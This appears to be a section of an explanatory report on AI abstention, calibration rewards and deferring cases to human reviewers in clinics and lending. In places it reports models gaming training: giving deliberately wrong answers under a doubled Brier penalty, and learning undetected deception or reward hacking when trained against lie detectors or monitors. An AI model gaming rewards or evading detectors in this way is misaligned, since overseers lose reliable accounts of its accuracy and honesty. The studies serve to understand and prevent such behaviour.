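### I-CALM

A prompt can also offer a reward for abstaining. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) combined three instructions, which were to state confidence, follow a short list of principles about honesty and evidence, and take account of announced scores. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right.

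To see whether the models abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention. They then added the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers given, and subtracted 1. This score is 0 for random abstention and 1 for perfect abstention. The main comparison used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, and a threshold on stated confidence set to give the same coverage:

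| Model | Coverage | Error rate, I-CALM | Error rate, threshold | Abstention score, I-CALM | Abstention score, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper's headline 28.7% improvement in the abstention score is an average across three models, one with a fall of 8% and two with rises of 16% and 78%. Most of the gain comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, a plain threshold on stated confidence worked better than the paper's method.

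Each part of the I-CALM prompt helped GPT-5 mini. Its abstention score fell from 0.44 to 0.33 without the payoffs, 0.30 without stated confidence and 0.38 without the principles. I-CALM was also much more useful than simply permitting "I don't know", which led Llama to abstain on 99.8% of questions.

However, the models did not follow the payoffs closely. If they had answered only when they were more than 70% likely to be right, fewer than 30% of their answers would have been wrong, but all three models got more than 30% wrong. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed the error rate, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the abstention reward from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 28.5%. With that reward the model should always have abstained, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. A clinic could use such a prompt to make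 a system more cautious, but not to set its error rate.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Training can reward accurate confidence directly. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score to a model that states its true probability of being right. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is proper, while the plain gap is not. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalties are:

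| Stated confidence | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared gap is smallest for the honest answer, but the plain gap rewards a model for claiming certainty.

A Brier penalty alone creates another problem, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a point for a right answer. A model that states its true probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the reward favors both accuracy and honest confidence.

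On a set of questions with some of the evidence removed, this method had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training, while accuracy was slightly lower (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, the error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The gain in ranking was less clear. On the original dataset, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the answer's token probabilities under ordinary training, but stated confidence did better on the other datasets.

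Doubling the Brier penalty relative to the correctness reward can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than trying. The expected reward for trying becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would expect −0.12 for trying and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in training (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). On the hardest questions in a similar dataset, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% with the doubled penalty but only to 20.3% with the single one. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of maths problems but made little difference on another.

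Even a well-designed reward may not produce a useful range of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence stayed at a few high values after training, because the model rarely stated low values and so had little chance to learn when they were appropriate.

### Training on the signal itself

Ordinary training can weaken a signal without anyone targeting it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows mathematically that rewarding only correctness, with nothing to preserve variety, favours putting all the probability on one line of reasoning. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers. Adding a reward for low entropy increased overconfidence, while adding one for high entropy reduced it.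 An entropy-based detector flags high values, so rewarding low entropy is close to rewarding the model for being flagged less often.

Other results show that training on an internal signal does not always spoil it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's hidden states could not directly change the reward. Training, combined with monitoring and a choice among 32 attempted corrections, cut false claims by 58%, while monitoring the untrained model cut them by roughly 31%. The reward probes selected good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's. One weakness is that the same outside model supplied the training labels and graded the results.

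Whether a model learns to game a signal it is trained on seems to depend on how the training is designed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector produced honest models in some conditions and undetected deception in others. Honesty was more likely with an accurate detector, less exploration during training and a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work as a training penalty, though better designs helped. These studies concern deception and cheating more than honest mistakes, but here too a developer should test a signal again after training on it, and preferably keep a different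 one for deciding when the model should defer.

A conformal threshold offers some protection against gaming if the clinic recalibrates it after each update, because a weakened score then makes the model abstain more often instead of letting more errors through.

### What an operator can choose

An operator can make a weak signal look useful by trying many versions of it. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) notes that attribution methods often disagree significantly about the same model and input, and that their results also depend on their settings. Five methods, two baselines and four measures of spread give 40 possible scores. An operator might test them all on 50 wrong answers and 450 right ones. If the scores were independent and carried no information, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.60 by chance, provided the operator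 also chose whether high or low spread signals an error. Correlated scores would give a somewhat smaller advantage. The operator can avoid this bias by choosing the score on one set of cases and reporting its performance on another.

An operator could also mislead by choosing which measure to report. It could advertise Moon's 91% abstention rate as caution, or a low error rate without stating what share of questions the model answered. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

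Some operators may want a model to abstain more often for certain people. A lender could avoid openly rejecting a group of applicants by calling their cases "uncertain" and sending them through a slow review. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an institution can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the abuse.

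Checking calibration exposes an institution that makes a model underreport its confidence for a targeted group. If the model is right about 95% of the group's cases but reports 60% confidence, it is clearly underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure this gap on a reference dataset. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, would show that the reported confidence came from the deployed model while keeping the model secret. The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group.

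## What happens when flagged cases go to people

Deferring a case helps only if the person who receives it does better than the model would have done, and has time to look at it. A clinic should therefore defer case x when

$$E[\ell_{\text{model}}\mid x] \;>\; E[\ell_{\text{person}}\mid x] + c$$

The two expectations are the average loss if the model decides and the average loss if the person decides. The added loss from review, c, includes the clinician's time and any harm from waiting. Chow's rule is the special case in which the right-hand side is the same for every input.

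Whether the system should defer depends on how serious each error is as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a missed emergency has a loss of 100, an unnecessary trip to the emergency department has a loss of 1, and a clinician's review adds 0.5. If a model tells an asthma patient to wait, and 20% of similar patients need emergency care, its expected loss is 20. A clinician who misses 5% of these emergencies and needlessly sends in half of the other patients has an expected loss of 1.4. The review raises this to 1.9, which is still far below 20, so the system should defer. If the model tells a patient with a sprained ankle to wait, and the chance that he needs emergency care is 0.3%, its expected loss is 0.3. That is less than the loss from the review alone, so the system should not defer.

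Deferring a message to clinicians may not help if they are slow to read it. If they take two days, the man with asthma does no better than he would have with ChatGPT Health's advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The scores in earlier sections estimate only how likely the model is to be wrong. Using them alone to choose cases for review assumes that people do better than the model on the cases where it is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is often unwarranted. Its examples are loan defaults and reoffending, where a reviewer can't predict the outcome any better than the model can. The case for deferral is stronger in triage, because a clinician can question or examine the patient and so get information the model didn't have.

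### How much there is to review

Zhao and colleagues' attribution-graph detector shows how large the cost of review can be. Suppose it checks 10,000 reasoning steps, of which 5% are wrong. The 5% is an assumption, used here to compare two tasks on equal terms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the errors, the results would be:

| | Arithmetic | GSM8K (word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct steps flagged (FPR@95) | 37.09% | 79.61% |
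| Errors flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Correct steps flagged | about 3,520 | about 7,560 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 12% | 6% |
| Errors missed | 25 | 25 |

At 30 seconds a step, reading the flagged steps would take 33 hours for arithmetic and 67 hours for GSM8K, compared with 83 hours to read everything. Even the same number of GSM8K steps chosen at random would have contained 80% of the errors.

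The share of flagged answers that are wrong also depends on how common errors are. Zhao and colleagues found error rates of 1.2% for arithmetic and 6.6% for GSM8K. At those rates, 3% of the flagged arithmetic answers and 8% of the flagged GSM8K answers would be wrong, so the arithmetic detector would produce a larger share of false alarms even though it is the better detector.

A clinic could reduce the number of flags by accepting more missed errors, but the benefit is limited. Averaged over all catch rates, about 14% of flagged answers on GSM8K and about 29% on arithmetic were wrong. A better AUROC also doesn't guarantee less reading for reviewers. When the researchers trained part of the detector further on chat data, its AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.702 to 0.720, but its FPR@95 also rose, from 79.61% to 83.27%. In the example above, that increase would add about 350 false alarms.

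Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong steps but also replaces 5% of the right ones with wrong ones. On arithmetic, the review would reduce the number of errors from 500 to about 250. On GSM8K, the reviewer would correct about 430 errors and introduce about 380, so 67 hours of work would reduce the total only to about 450. To reduce errors on GSM8K at all, the reviewer has to be right about more than 94% of the flagged steps, because the model is already right about 94% of them.

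Judging whether a flagged step is correct may be harder than it sounds. Four of the researchers labelled about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps by hand, with at least two people reading each step, and they agreed 87.3% of the time. They mostly disagreed about steps that followed an earlier mistake, where it is unclear what counts as correct. The researchers removed such steps from their final data, but reviewers would still encounter them in practice.

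Clinicians' time is also limited. If a system flags 80 messages a day and the clinicians can read 50, the queue grows by 30 a day, and after a week 210 patients are waiting. A clinic in this position should rank cases by how much a review is expected to reduce the loss, and defer only as many as its staff can read promptly.

### Learning to defer

Ranking cases this way requires an estimate of the person's errors as well as the model's. "Learning to defer" trains a system to use both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which aimed to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models, and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. A typical training objective is to minimise

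$$E\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,(\ell(m,y)+c)\big]$$

where f(x) is the model's answer, m is the person's answer, y is the right answer, and r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The system pays for the model's mistakes when it answers, and for the person's mistakes and time when it defers.

The result can be the opposite of a rule based on the model's uncertainty. Suppose a clinic has two kinds of case:

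| | Model's error rate | Clinician's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous rashes | 20% | 25% |
| 100 messages that one further question would settle | 10% | 2% |

If the model answers every case, it makes 30 errors. A rule that defers the cases with the higher model error rate sends the rashes to the clinician and raises the total to 35. Deferring the other cases instead lowers it to 22. A perfect detector of the model's errors would partly avoid this problem by flagging individual mistakes, but attribution spread and the other scores are far from perfect, and many of the cases they flag would be hard for everyone.

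The main burden is collecting the training data. For each case, the developer needs both the right answer and a clinician's answer, even if the system would normally handle the case alone. Recent research tries to reduce this burden. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on several experts, on experts who change over time, and on training with some of the experts' answers missing while controlling how much work each expert receives.

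Old records may also be a poor guide to how clinicians will behave once the system starts deferring cases to them. Clinicians will see a harder mix of cases, with many false alarms, and will know that the system abstained.

### How people respond to an AI that abstains

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's abstention affects people's use of the advice it does give. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

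For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the third to sixth, and the instructions explained that it gave advice only when this was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
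|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of people was statistically significant, but the fall among the 340 could have been due to chance. The self-rated experts did not become more willing to take advice. Among those whose initial answer was wrong, acceptance of the constant adviser fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session, while acceptance of the selective one stayed roughly level, going from 60.6% to 67.2%.

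Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced mental effort. The experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

Another possible explanation is that the constant adviser annoyed people more. On the two decisions where the selective AI could have abstained, the constant one recommended an equally good alternative whatever the person had chosen, so people who had already chosen well were needlessly advised to switch. The researchers found no sign that people who faced more disagreement from the adviser accepted less advice later. However, they checked this only among the experts with the constant adviser, a fraction of the 115, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

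For deferral, the larger limitation is that the abstentions were random and all the advice was correct. Random abstentions can't show whether people decide better when they know that a model was unsure, and trusting the remaining advice more could only help because none of it was wrong. In a real system, some unflagged answers are wrong, and a clinician who has become more willing to accept advice may accept those too.

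Studies of professionals suggest that a steady stream of advice wears people out. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results in their final judgements because reconciling those results with their own views took too much effort. They also cite 2017 research by Ancker and colleagues on "alert fatigue", in which large numbers of alerts made clinicians less likely to act on them. Neither study tested deferral, but a reviewer on GSM8K would read about 16 correct steps for every error, and at that sort of ratio people learn to click through without checking.

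The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, Jussupow and colleagues found both problems among radiologists. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, and novices to follow incorrect advice. A clinic that sends all its deferred cases to junior staff to save money might therefore get less protection than it expects, particularly if those staff see the model's answer first.

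### What the reviewer should see

A system can defer a case without showing its own answer, or show the answer with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues call these "selective abstention" and "selective friction". In their version of friction, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

Showing the reviewer the model's answer preserves information, and even an uncertain prediction may be better than nothing, but it can also anchor the reviewer. A clinician who reads "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" before reading the asthma patient's message may be slower to notice the carbon dioxide level. Warnings may not prevent anchoring. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score in sentencing if five written warnings came with it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little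 ability to evaluate the score and may be anchored by it anyway.

Reviewers who do override a model may also fail to improve on it. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most decision-makers' overrides either were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. A small group did beat the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

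A clinic could instead have clinicians record their own decision before they see the model's, as participants in the finance experiment did. This takes longer, but it prevents the model's decision from anchoring the clinician's first one, and it produces the records that learning to defer requires.

Showing reviewers the attribution pattern as well, since it may be the reason for the flag, could help when the location of the attribution exposes a mistake. If a model has taken its answer from a misleading sentence, as in Ye and Durrett's altered questions, highlighting that sentence would show a reviewer where to look, which an entropy score alone would not do.

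But highlights can also persuade people without informing them. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health mentioned the man's carbon dioxide level and then discounted it. A highlight on that number could reassure a clinician that the model had considered it, but the error was in what the model concluded from it. In the small open models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined, most of the attribution fell on features for the multiple-choice instructions, and a clinician would learn nothing about the patient from seeing that.

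A clinic could test whether highlights help before relying on them, by giving clinicians the same flagged cases with and without highlights and making the model's advice wrong in half of them. The highlights are worth showing if they lead clinicians to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If clinicians accept more of both equally, the highlights are only making the model more persuasive.

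### Abstention that falls unevenly on groups

Models are often less certain about people who are poorly represented in their training data, so a single threshold can defer some groups far more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues analyse a threshold on the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction. For example, a threshold of 0.9 bits defers everyone whose predicted probability is between about 0.32 and 0.68. If patchy credit histories push more applicants from one group into this range, more of them will face a slow manual review, even if they are just as likely to repay as applicants who get an immediate answer.

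Abstention can also make the remaining answers worse for a group while the overall figures improve. Suppose a system abstains on 100 of 900 majority patients and 40 of 100 minority patients:

| | Errors if it answers everyone | Errors among those it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 800 (4%) |
| Minority | 30 of 100 (30%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 55 of 860 (6%) |

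The overall error rate has halved, but the minority patients who still get an answer are more likely to get a wrong one. This happens when a model is confident in most of its mistakes about a group, so it abstains mainly on cases it would have got right. The overall error rate doesn't show this problem, so a clinic should calculate coverage and selective risk for each group.

Being deferred isn't always a disadvantage. A deferred loan applicant has to wait for an individual loan officer's judgement, but a deferred triage patient may get prompt attention from a clinician. In the table, the minority patients with the most reason to complain are the 60 whose cases the system kept.

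Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination under UK law, because entropy isn't a close enough stand-in for a characteristic such as race or sex. It could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation would then have to justify it as a proportionate way of reducing errors, and explain why less restrictive measures would not work, such as recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, or showing the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds because everyone goes through the same process. Their analysis uses two hypothetical cases and no experiment, and they say it is uncertain whether warnings lead to better decisions. A lender could still see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse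 the loan out of caution or prejudice.

Sargeant and colleagues also point to a bad incentive in data protection law. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies certain safeguards to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so a firm may be able to avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves nearly everything. To make this harder, they recommend recording the model's entropy, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

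### Deferral by rule

An operator can also decide who reviews which cases without any measure of uncertainty. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), review by physicians has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
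2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

Other rules restrict the system to adult patients, exclude severe acne, and let it choose only topical treatments from a list approved in advance.

These stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on its confidence in each case. This makes the workload predictable and avoids relying on a detector that could fail. The reviews also provide evidence about the error rate. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 3%, and with none in 500 it is about 0.6%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in earlier use. If clinicians disagreed with 4 of the first 100, the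 upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 9%.

Reviewing prescriptions after patients receive them works for acne creams, because a physician can usually correct a mistake the next day, but it would not have helped the man with asthma.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A sample of that size can miss rare errors for some time. If 5 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them.

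In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the 14 board members signed the board's letter. So even with a fixed schedule of reviews, people can disagree about how much oversight is enough.

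A random sample is also an inefficient way to find errors. Suppose physicians can review 100 of 1,000 prescriptions, and 20 are wrong. On average, a random sample would include 2 of the 20. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the 100 prescriptions ranked riskiest would include about 9 if the score had an AUROC of 0.80, and 3 or 4 if it had an AUROC of 0.60. A good signal would help a clinic with limited staff a lot, but one as weak as Snyder and colleagues' attribution classifier would add little. The clinic would still need to check some unflagged cases at random.

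Rules based on the patient's condition can catch errors that signals from the model miss. A triage system could refer every asthma patient whose rescue inhaler has not worked to a clinician, regardless of the model's confidence or the spread of its attributions. That rule would have caught the man's case in the ChatGPT Health test. It works because doctors already know that a failed inhaler is dangerous, so this approach can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.
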